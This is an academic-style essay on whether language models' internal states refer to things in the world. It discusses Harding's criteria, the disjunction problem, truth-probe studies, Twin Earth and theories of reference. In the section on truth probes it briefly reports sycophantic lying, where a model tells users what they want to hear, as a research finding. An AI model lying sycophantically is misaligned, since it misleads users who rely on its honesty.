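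Reference seems to need more than this. A state that refers to something is, like a name, neither true nor false by itself, but a model can apply it to the wrong thing. In the earlier example of a story set in Paris, Texas, the model formed its usual Paris state and described the summer evenings of northern France. If that state refers to the French capital, the model misapplied it. If it refers to whatever place causes it, then it referred to the town in Texas this time, and the model could never misapply it. Saying that the state refers to Paris would then add nothing to a list of the occasions on which it appears.

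### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, tries to make the possibility of error something that researchers can test. She starts with a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and a property of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. She proposes that a model's activations represent the property if they meet three criteria:

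- **Information:** the activations bear information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activation for some input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The formal version of the information criterion requires a probe with a low average loss on new inputs. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

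*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If nouns and verbs are equally common, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

The other two criteria require an edit *a* that changes the activation. Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers read the property, so Harding uses a set of successful probes as stand-ins for the ways they might do it. For every probe *g* in this set, the edits must satisfy these conditions:

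| Criterion | Condition on the edit | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Use | *H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)) | Worse |
| Misrepresentation | *D*(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < *D*(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*)) | Better |

Here *p* gives the true probabilities of the labels, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from *p*. The edit for use makes the probes less certain, while the edit for misrepresentation moves their probabilities towards *p*. Both edits must leave probes for other properties almost unchanged.

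The output must also change in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, an edit that removes that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would also change the output, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model uses this information, because both verbs are singular.

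Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The model may be taking "waltzes" for a verb. Suppose the probes give "noun" a probability of 0.2. Editing the activation to raise this to 0.9 reduces the divergence from about 2.3 bits to 0.15. If the model then rates the sentence as more grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If the rating stays the same, the mistake probably had another cause.

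This test is more demanding than activation patching, in which researchers insert an activation from another input and have to assume that it represents that input correctly. Harding instead edits the activation toward the true label. But she presents the test as an ideal that real experiments can only approximate, because nobody can try every plausible probe or keep every other property unchanged. She suggests fitting several probes and comparing the edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size.

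The researcher also chooses the task and the property to test. Harding deliberately leaves these choices to the researcher because she wants to set aside the question of how a model's states connect to the world. In the story about Texas, a researcher could move the latitude reading from 49 to 34 and see whether the descriptions improve. They may well improve if the researcher scores them against the facts about the town. That result would show that the state was wrong by the researcher's standard, but not that the standard comes from the state itself.

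### Whether a definition of representation needs error

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) rejects the third criterion. On his account, a system's state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He leaves open whether these conditions are also necessary.

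Harding includes the third criterion because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures. Yetman replies that failure depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is accurate. Drivers who hold an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, while those who stay on the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

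These examples show that inaccuracy and failure don't always occur together, but not that something could be a map without being able to be wrong. The second map is a good example because most of it is wrong, and Harding requires only that error be possible in principle. The example of knowledge is no more convincing, because a person who knows that Cairo is in Egypt has a belief that would have been false if Cairo were elsewhere.

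Whether the criterion is needed depends on the question. Yetman asks whether language models process representations at all or only look up memorised answers, and he stays neutral about whether they represent text or the wider world. His four conditions may be enough to answer that question. To establish whether a state refers to a city, we need to separate the city from everything else the state carries information about, and a standard of error helps us do that.

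Yetman's other criticism, that Harding's criteria show only that a state represents a property for one task, is harder to answer. A map of Toronto, by contrast, helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. If a state was wrong about where Cairo is when the model estimated daylight there, but not when it estimated temperature, it would be a strange sort of representation of Cairo's location.

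*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement by distinguishing three levels at which researchers talk about representations. The levels serve different purposes, and the later ones are not necessarily more correct.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | What can count as misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It depends statistically on something | Nothing |
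| Usable | It holds information relevant to a goal, or in a format that some reader could use | A failure at the supposed task, or an error by the supposed reader |
| Used | It affects later processing or behaviour | Behaviour that would have suited a different situation |

Their example for the first level is a person who wears prism glasses that flip the image and reaches left for a cup on the right. Because the flip is perfectly regular, the person's visual system carries as much information about the cup as anyone else's. An account that mentions only information therefore can't attribute the mistake to misrepresentation.

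At the second level, researchers assume a task. A region of the human brain responds strongly to faces, and people often see faces in electrical outlets. If that region responded identically to faces and outlets, it would carry information about "face or outlet", and its response to an outlet would be correct. But if researchers assume its task is to detect other people, that response is an error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this level cannot settle disagreements about the task.

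The third level adds causal evidence, which for language models comes from interventions. This evidence still doesn't determine what a state represents. Biologists have long known which activity in a frog's brain leads it to snap at prey, but they still debate what that activity represents.

### Horses, and cows at night

Philosophers call the difficulty with faces and outlets the disjunction problem. In the standard example, someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The cow has produced the internal state that horses usually produce. Either the state means "horse" and misrepresents the cow, or it means "horse or cow at night" and is correct.

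Researchers can't use a probe's accuracy to decide between them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers show a model 1,000 pictures and record when a certain state is active.

| Picture | Number shown | State active |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 500 | 500 |
| Cow by day | 400 | 0 |
| Cow at night | 100 | 100 |

If the researchers label the pictures "horse" and "not horse", the state fails to match the label in 100 cases, an error rate of 10%. If they use "horse or cow at night" and "neither" instead, it always matches. Choosing the label with the fewest errors would therefore always favour the disjunction. If the state were also active for one particular dog, the researchers could add the dog to the label, so no state would ever be wrong by this method.

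The error rate can still be strong evidence against a proposed content, for example if the state is active for half of the horses and most of the dogs. It can also help researchers decide where to look more closely, because the 10% could have several sources. Some labels may be wrong. The probe may miss a difference between the activations for cows at night and for horses. A better probe should then find the difference, provided that a control task shows it isn't just memorising. Or the model may treat those cows as it treats horses. None of these findings would show whether the state means "horse" or "horse or cow at night", because the two descriptions differ only in whether the 100 cases are called errors.

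Harding's test doesn't settle which label is correct either, because it only shows which label fits a given task, and someone has to choose the task. With the label "horse", the correcting edit switches the state off for cows at night. That should improve the output if the task is to name the animal, but it makes the output worse if the task is to warn a driver about large animals on the road. With the label "horse or cow at night", there is nothing to correct. Many philosophers base the task on what selection or training favoured.

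The same problem arises with text. A model's internal state for Paris could mean "Paris in France", or it could mean "Paris in France, or the one in Texas when a story is set there". Under the second reading, the model that described French evenings represented the city correctly and only drew the wrong conclusion from that representation.

### Whether only predictions matter

A practical researcher may reply that this is a dispute about words, because once we know what predictions follow from the state, there is nothing more to settle about what it means. On this view, if someone sees the shape in the field and confidently expects a torch to reveal a mane, but it reveals horns, they were wrong. If they thought a mane and horns equally likely, "horse or cow" describes their state well enough.

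This reply has considerable merit because it separates the two contents without relying on how researchers label pictures. In a language model, they could activate the state during a story about a dark field and compare the probabilities the model gives to the animal neighing and mooing. A much higher probability for neighing would be evidence that the state's content is "horse".

But the reply works only if predictions have content of their own. The expectation of a mane is wrong about the cow only if it is an expectation of a mane, and not of "a mane, or horns on a cow at night". The disjunction problem therefore also applies to the prediction. For people, the problem may stop at what they see when the torch comes on, but for a model trained only to predict text, it stops at the next word.

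A wrong prediction of the next word is an objective error that nobody has to interpret. But it is an error about text, which is why "Warsaw" remained a good prediction in Williams's case of Poland moving its capital to Kraków. Similarly, if a story's narrator mistakes a cow for a horse and never finds out, a model whose horse state is active will predict the story well, so the state is correct by this standard even though the animal is a cow.

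A state used to make predictions about the world can also be useful without being accurate. Baker and colleagues note that an animal may do better with a state for "a predator is nearby" that is often wrong, because running from nothing does much less harm than failing to run from a predator. The state is useful partly because it gives false alarms, but those alarms are still errors. Predictions are therefore good evidence about how a model treats its own state and can rule out contents that don't fit, but they don't turn a text-only model's errors into errors about cows.

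### How well truth probes generalise

Researchers have worked most on states that seem to mark statements as true or false. These states suit the test because one that marks a false statement as true is wrong. They also have their own disjunction problem, since a state might mark truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as whether two names often appear together. Researchers separate the two as they would latitude and temperature, by testing a probe on statements where one occurs without the other.

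In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) did this at every layer of four models that Meta and Google released in 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each linear probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

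In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, a probe fitted to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from the fourth layer onward. Between layers 4 and 10, it scored about 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" because it nearly always labeled true ones false and false ones true. From the middle layers onward, it worked on both kinds.

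In the early layers, the probe classifies the statement that Paris is not in Australia as false, although it is true. This is what one would expect if the state records whether a city and a country belong together, since Paris and Australia don't. Simple positive statements are true exactly when the city and country belong together, so accuracy on them can't show which of the two the probe detects. In the later layers, the model seems to have combined the match with the word "not", and the state is better described as tracking truth.

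Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder. These scores come from layer 25 of the same model:

| Probe fitted to | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sums | Simple, negated and paired facts about cities | 0.96 |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", with two cities listed | The same kind of claim with five cities listed | 0.57 |
| The same kind of claim with five cities listed | New claims of that kind | 0.82 |
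| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | below 0.65 |

Sums and cities have almost no words in common, so the result in the first row is hard to explain by patterns of wording. It suggests that the model has some general state for a correct statement. The second and third rows show the limit of that state. A probe fitted to activations for the longer lists does find information about whether the claim is true, but along a different direction from the one for short lists.

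The wording of the prompt also matters. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the direction found without the question. With the question added, probes fitted to one-step sums reached a perfect average score on the facts about cities. A model that only has to continue a text may not compute whether each sentence is true, so a probe's failure without the question doesn't necessarily mean that the model gets the fact wrong. The researchers didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so their results don't show which of these directions the models use.

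*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, a large model from late 2024, on five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. Probes fitted to any one type worked well on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a single direction can work for all of them, although researchers may not find it from one type alone. The probes carried over to sycophantic lying better in base models than in the chat models made from them. This suggests that the later training separated the representation of sycophantic lying from those of other kinds of falsehood.

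The probes' success with fictional truth is a reason for caution in using them as evidence of reference. It is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, but Holmes does not exist. A direction that classifies such statements in the same way as statements about Paris may track what is correct according to the relevant source, not only what is true of the world.

### Fitting truth probes with and without labels

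The first truth probes were less reliable than these, and their failures explain why researchers now test negation and wording carefully. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used statements labelled true or false about topics such as cities, animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained a small nonlinear network to predict the label from a model's activations on all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

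A method that needs labels can teach a probe what the labeller believes. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), tried to avoid this by using only the logic of negation. They paired each statement *x*⁺ with its negation *x*⁻, without saying which was true, and looked for a probe *p* that minimised

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

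The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises the uninformative solution of giving both a probability of 0.5.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
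| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the method can divide the statements into two groups, but identifying the true group requires other information. The method also can't distinguish truth from any other property that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it. "Most people would agree with this" and "this character in the story would say this" are both close to being such properties. The loss measures only how the probe's outputs fit together, so a low value is evidence that the outputs are coherent, but not that they match the facts.

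Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods on LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) and found that neither generalised in some very basic ways. The supervised probes trained on positive statements failed on the negated versions. A person who believes that Paris is in France will reject the claim that Paris is not in France, so whatever the probes had found didn't behave like a belief.

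Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and used the difference as a direction. In Llama-2 models, these directions carried over to different topics and sentence structures. Adding or subtracting them could also make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. This is evidence that the model uses the directions, and the earlier probes lacked such evidence.

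Later studies qualify this success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their results with those of classifiers that receive only the words of each statement. On most of the datasets, such a classifier performed close to chance, so wording alone doesn't explain the probes' success there. The same isn't true of transfer between datasets, where a classifier fitted to statements of the form "*A* is larger than *B*" was wrong about every statement of the form "*A* is smaller than *B*", presumably because it had learned to label a statement true when the first number was big.

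In the same test, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was right only 7% of the time, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model 55%. The smaller model's probe gave almost perfectly reversed answers, so it had probably detected a state for the order of the two numbers. That state may have been entirely correct, so the 7% score doesn't show that the model was wrong about nearly every comparison. The larger model's 55% is little better than guessing but far above what wording alone would produce.

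Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models use two directions, one that represents truth whatever the sentence's form and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that this is accurate for the layer Bürger's team examined but not for the whole network. At layer 7 of the Llama model, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 could have concluded that the model has no state for truth.

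### Four standards for belief-like states

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a state found by a probe should meet to count as similar to a belief. Only one of the four involves comparing the state with the facts.

| Standard | What it asks | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the state mostly mark true statements as true? | The state and the facts |
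| Coherence | Do its verdicts fit together, as for a statement and its negation? | The state's verdicts with one another |
| Uniformity | Does the same state work across subjects? | The state in different domains |
| Use | Does the model rely on it to decide what to write? | The state and the model's output |

A model trained on a large, internally consistent body of fiction in which Cairo is the capital of Norway might have a state that marks "Cairo is in Norway" as true and its negation as false. The state might work equally well for statements about rivers and kings, and govern everything the model writes. It would then meet the standards of coherence, uniformity (apart from any demand for accuracy in each domain) and use. It would fail the standard of accuracy if researchers used an atlas to label statements as true or false, but pass if they used the novels.

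A probe's accuracy therefore connects the internal state to the world only if the labels record facts about the world. Even when the labels come from an atlas, a high score doesn't show that the facts determine whether the state is correct. Most true statements in a test are also widely repeated, so the state may track how often a statement is repeated rather than whether it is true.

The four standards also apply more narrowly than Harding's criteria. Yetman argues that coherence and uniformity may be reasonable requirements for beliefs but not for representations in general. Visual illusions support his argument. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer. The visual state is incoherent with the belief, but it still represents the lines, although incorrectly.

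Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and both lists require use. But *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats her misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes, probably because a belief-like state with the content "this statement is true" is obviously wrong whenever it marks a false statement as true. That is reasonable once the state's content is settled, but the disjunction problem is about how to settle it. A researcher who claims that a state marks truth, and not popularity, therefore still needs evidence that its mistakes are mistakes about truth.

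Researchers could look for that evidence with a correcting edit like Harding's. Many people say, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If a model's truth state marks this claim as true, researchers could edit the state to mark it as false, then ask the model related questions, such as whether an astronaut on the Moon could use the wall to find Beijing. Better answers across many such claims would show that the state had been causing factual errors. But, as in the Kraków case, the same edit may make the model worse at predicting what people write, and the experiment can't determine which effect should decide whether the original state was wrong.

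## Facts outside the model that theories of reference require

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks, tastes and behaves like water. Before the discovery of chemistry, a person on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have the same beliefs about the liquid they each call "water". Putnam concluded that their words refer to different substances, because each person belongs to a community that uses the word for the liquid around it. According to this view, called externalism, what a word or thought refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker.

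### Two games and one set of weights

A similar argument applies to networks. Suppose one club plays Othello on wooden boards and another plays it on a grid of lamps that follows the same rules. Both clubs record their moves with the same 60 tokens, and by chance they play the same 20 million games. Engineers train one network on each club's records, with the same starting weights and the games in the same order. Every training update is then the same, so the finished networks are identical.

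The argument has three premises:

1. Identical networks give identical results in every probe and every intervention.
2. Engineers can arrive at identical networks from records of different things.
3. If the states of these networks refer to anything, they refer to what their own training records were about, which is discs for one network and lamps for the other.

It follows that probe and intervention results don't determine what a network's states refer to.

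The first premise is hard to deny, because the results depend only on the weights, the inputs and the labels researchers choose. A probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" would have the same weights and accuracy on both networks, whether the labels came from discs or lamps.

One objection to the second premise is that games are a special case. Duplicating a model trained on ordinary text would require another world whose inhabitants had written the same billions of sentences about other things. Such a world is far-fetched, but the conclusion only requires that it be possible.

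Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Externalists accept it. Philosophers who think content depends only on how a system's states relate to one another reject it, because those relations are the same in both networks. A sceptic who thinks neither network's states refer to anything can accept the whole argument.

The argument weakens claims about real models only to a limited extent. Nobody has built the lamp game, and the engineers who trained Othello-GPT know where their lists came from. But they know this from the history of the training data, so a claim about reference has to include that history and a theory of why it matters.

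### Selection by training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (final version published February 2026) set two conditions for reference. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They call this referential grounding and distinguish it from four other things people mean by "grounding": links to sensory or motor states, links to other linguistic representations, agreement between speakers on how to use words, and links to a body of stored knowledge. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) holds that their problem remains unsolved but agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to it.

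A text-only model can meet the information condition fairly easily, because it learns from what people write about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of books and instruments. The function condition is harder to meet, because success in prediction training means predicting the right token, and that standard concerns text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the right token the model's proximate function. They argue that the model's states can also acquire an ultimate function that involves the world, such as helping the model describe things accurately.

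Their main argument is about the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges see two answers to each question and choose the more truthful one. Engineers then adjust the model by a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log( *p*(*y*⁺) / *p*₀(*y*⁺) ) − log( *p*(*y*⁻) / *p*₀(*y*⁻) ) ] )

Here *y*⁺ is the answer the judge preferred and *y*⁻ is the other, *p* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 at the start. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

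Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process favours internal states that carry information about the world, because they help the model give truthful answers. The states would then have the function of carrying that information, and could fail at it. A model that often gets facts wrong can still have states that refer, just as a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping.

But the facts about Aswan affect the loss only through the judges' choices. If the judges rely on guidebooks that place Aswan too far north, training will favour states that encode the guidebooks' position. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges were supposed to choose the truthful answer, so their mistakes are failures of the selection process. That is reasonable, but it makes the standard of correctness depend on what the engineers wanted. A reader commenting on the Coelho Mollo and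 Millière retrospective makes a related objection, that such a system gets its meaning from the people who set its targets and interpret its outputs.

The argument is stronger where judges check answers against measurements, because the judges then favor answers that match the world, whatever they believed beforehand. How a company collected its ratings is therefore evidence about reference that probes cannot provide. This fits Williams's view that a model's standard of success depends on how engineers trained it.

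Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT. They think its states have the function of carrying information about the board, because tracking the board helped the model predict legal moves. They expect this only in limited domains, since most text doesn't follow rules as strict as a game's. They add that a prompt can set a task about the world without further training, for example by giving a few colour words with their numerical codes and asking for the next code.

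On this theory, the two game networks refer to different things because training favoured their states for tracking different things. Internal evidence is still relevant because probes can test the information condition. Probes fitted to copies of a model saved before and after training on human ratings could also show whether that training changed the state.

### Identical models with different histories

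A theory that bases reference on history has the odd consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether their states refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM", named after a philosophers' story in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a man. Engineers give a new network random weights that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The new network would write the same answers, but they hold that none of its states would refer to anything, because no process had selected those states and so nothing would make one output correct and another incorrect. Even brief training would begin to change this.

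In a second case, a model trained only on prediction happens to end up with the same weights as one also trained on human ratings. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the first model's states refer only as far as training on prediction allows. If a state in the second model refers because of the human ratings, the same state in the first model would lack that reference.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks the view that only chatbots refer has implausible consequences. Suppose a model is already so good that training on human ratings leaves it unchanged. On that view, the model would start to refer after this training, even though its weights stayed the same. Søgaard adds that engineers constantly copy models and make separate versions, so some copies would have semantic understanding and others would not, purely because of how each was copied.

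The problem with copies seems less serious. A copied file has its weights because of the training that produced the original, so it can share the original's history, as a reprinted map shares the survey behind the first printing. The unchanged model is harder to explain, but biologists recognise a similar case. Natural selection can preserve a trait for millions of years by removing variants. If engineers compared the model with variants and kept it because its answers were true, they also selected it.

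Jumbly Grindrod objects that training on human ratings is too small a part of a model's development to determine whether the model refers, since earlier training explains most of what it can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and reference are separate, because even simple animals have states that are about things, and a system could produce impressive results without such states. This answers Grindrod's objection as stated, but it also means that better performance is not in itself evidence of reference.

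### Chains of word use

Another group of theories ties reference to the history of words. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) begins with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to anyone. Luke, a student who has read only that sentence about Giuseppe Peano, texts it to a friend. His text is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about Peano. Luke's one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so his beliefs can't explain why his word refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of the name, which leads back through other speakers to Peano.

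They argue that language models receive words with the same kind of history. Text doesn't show a model which thing a name refers to, just as Luke's reading didn't show him. Whether the model refers depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. They leave that open, but note that chatbots at least take part in conversations much as people do. They also imagine a person called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write messages on it. Most people would probably say that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano.

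In the 2025 reply *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag objects that a word's history can't fix its reference by itself. Mandelkern and Linzen can say that "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not XYZ because only H₂O played a part in the word's history. But this doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Oxygen was also present whenever people used the word near water, because it is part of every water molecule.

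Ostertag considers the reply that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure samples of H₂O and not for pure oxygen. But chemists vary in what they count as water. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept a mixture that would ruin a sensitive experiment with isotopes. So ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and it's hard to see how they could without beliefs or intentions.

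Internal evidence could help with the oxygen problem. If interventions on a model's "water" state changed its answers about rain, swimming and thirst, and interventions on its "oxygen" state changed its answers about breathing and rust, then the model's use of the "water" state would fit water better than oxygen.

| Candidate referent | Part of the word's history on Earth | Fits how the model uses the state |
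|---|---|---|
| H₂O | Yes | Yes |
| XYZ | No | Yes |
| Oxygen | Yes | No |

Only H₂O passes both tests. A theory that uses both relies on what the model does with the word as well as on the word's history, so it is not the simple theory that Ostertag attacks. It can still leave more than one candidate. For example, "Cairo" can mean the city proper or the whole urban area, and both are part of the name's history and fit most of what people say about Cairo.

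These theories are about words, so applying them to internal states requires a further premise. If a model uses a state to process the name "Cairo", the state might inherit the name's reference. Probes and interventions can support that premise by identifying the state. They can also show which sense of a word a model is using. Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense, so the vector for "kiwi" in a sentence may show whether the word means the bird or the fruit.

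### Whether the chain needs intentions

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke says that the chain by which a name passes from speaker to speaker depends on the speakers' intentions. A person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, they are not referring to the emperor when they call the aardvark by that name.

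Fintan Mallory therefore argues that a chatbot's words are not part of the chain. The training text causally affects the chatbot's output, but the chatbot doesn't intentionally repeat anyone's use of a name. Ostertag thinks that language models' words could in principle refer if the models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either is the case.

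Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the intention can't be very demanding. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem, but he refers to Peano anyway. Small children use names successfully without ever thinking about reference or speech communities. Reference might require only an implicit intention to use words as others do. Ants don't have this intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen think it would take a good deal of philosophy of mind to find out whether language models have it.

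In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and tries to explain how their words could refer without intentions. In his view, a person's intention when learning a name ensures that they keep using it as others used it. They need no further intention each time they use the name, as long as they don't decide to use it differently. A language model can't form this intention, but engineers designed its training to make it use words as the training text does. Koch argues that the training therefore serves the same purpose as the intention.

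This makes reference very easy to achieve. A table that counts which word follows which in a library, and generates sentences from those counts, is also built to use names as the library does, though it does so badly. If Koch is right, the name "Obama" in its output may refer to Barack Obama. Koch could accept this, since his argument is about whether words refer, not whether a speaker does. But the table has no internal state for Obama's career or Cairo's latitude, so Koch's argument leaves open whether a model's internal states refer.

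Koch also considers theories on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Gareth Evans proposed such a theory because names can change their reference without anyone intending it. This version suits internal states better than Kripke's does. Probes could help identify what information a model associates with "Cairo", and researchers could then trace where most of it came from. But Evans had beliefs in mind, so anyone applying his theory to models would have to argue that their stored information is enough like beliefs.

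If reference requires an intention to follow common usage, probes might one day find a state in the model that works like one. But the same questions would arise about that state's content.

### Conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think much of this argument is misdirected. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they defend a conceptual-role theory, on which a state's meaning consists in its relations to other states. On this view, the concept of a city gets its meaning from its connections with streets, mayors, maps and so on. They point out that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent. They conclude that whether a model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so nobody can settle the question by looking at its architecture, training data or objective.

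On Piantadosi and Hill's theory, the Othello network and the lamp network have states with the same meaning. The theory is attractive to researchers who use probes and interventions because it makes their results almost the only evidence that matters. But those results would support a claim about what a model's Cairo state means, not the claim that it refers to Cairo. Putnam's permutation argument shows why relations among states can't establish reference, and the theory doesn't require them to establish it.

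Some philosophers hold that a state's content has two parts, one determined by its conceptual role and the other by its history of external causes. On this view, the two game networks would share the first part but differ in what their states refer to.

| Theory | What fixes the referent | The Othello and lamp networks | What probes and interventions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by training | What training favoured the state for tracking | Refer to discs and lamps respectively | Whether the state carries the information and affects the output |
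| Chains of word use | The history of the word among speakers | Refer to different things, if the move tokens count as names | Which state the model uses for a word, and in which sense |
| Speakers' intentions | An intention to use the word as others do | Neither refers, unless it has such an intention | Possibly a state that works like an intention |
| Conceptual role | Nothing, because meaning doesn't require a referent | Same meaning | Nearly all the evidence |

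### The verdicts of two surveys

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 journal article, is more optimistic than most of this literature. It argues that language models meet five conditions from philosophical theories of representation: their internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. It concludes that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leaves open whether they have beliefs and desires.

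Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences produced by simple processes with hidden states. Someone who knew how such a process worked could use the sequence so far to calculate the probability of each hidden state. The networks' activations formed the geometric pattern expected from these probabilities, and carried information about the future beyond the next token. A text-only model might likewise encode hypotheses about whatever produced its text, but these experiments don't show that the hidden states were physical things.

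The survey also describes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After seeing examples of only some compass directions, the model could name the others, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. The survey cites this as evidence that the model has a stable set of relations among directions. The result also supports the externalist position, since the same relations fitted different directions in the grid depending on which examples the model received.

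The survey accepts that structure may not be enough to settle what a state is about, but it is more permissive about which causal connections count. A barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The survey finds no reason to reject the indirect path from cats through writing to a model's activations as another acceptable kind of causal connection.

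Its case for selection is weaker. It says that a weight's function depends on its role in reducing the model's errors during training. When a model is trained on prediction, those errors are about the next token, so someone still has to show why the function concerns cats and not words. The evidence for the five conditions also comes partly from different models. The evidence that states affect behaviour comes from several models, including Othello-GPT and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while much of the evidence about structure comes from GPT-3 and from older models tested on colour terms. A single state that met all five conditions would be better evidence.

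Søgaard distinguishes five positions that people have defended and proposes a sixth:

| Position | Claim about language models |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have only syntax |
| 2 | They relate meanings to one another but don't refer |
| 3 | They refer because their internal structure matches the world |
| 4 | They refer because they belong to chains of communication |
| 5 | Only chatbots trained on human feedback refer |
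| 6 (Søgaard's own) | They refer through both internal structure and outside causes |

He thinks internal structure is the more natural explanation for words such as colour terms, and chains of communication for proper names. He suspects that defenders of the first two positions mostly agree with each other, since models are too small to memorise their training text and must draw some inferences. The states of models of different languages have lined up well enough to produce a bilingual dictionary without translated examples. Against the second position, he argues that this would be impossible for a model without any referential semantics.

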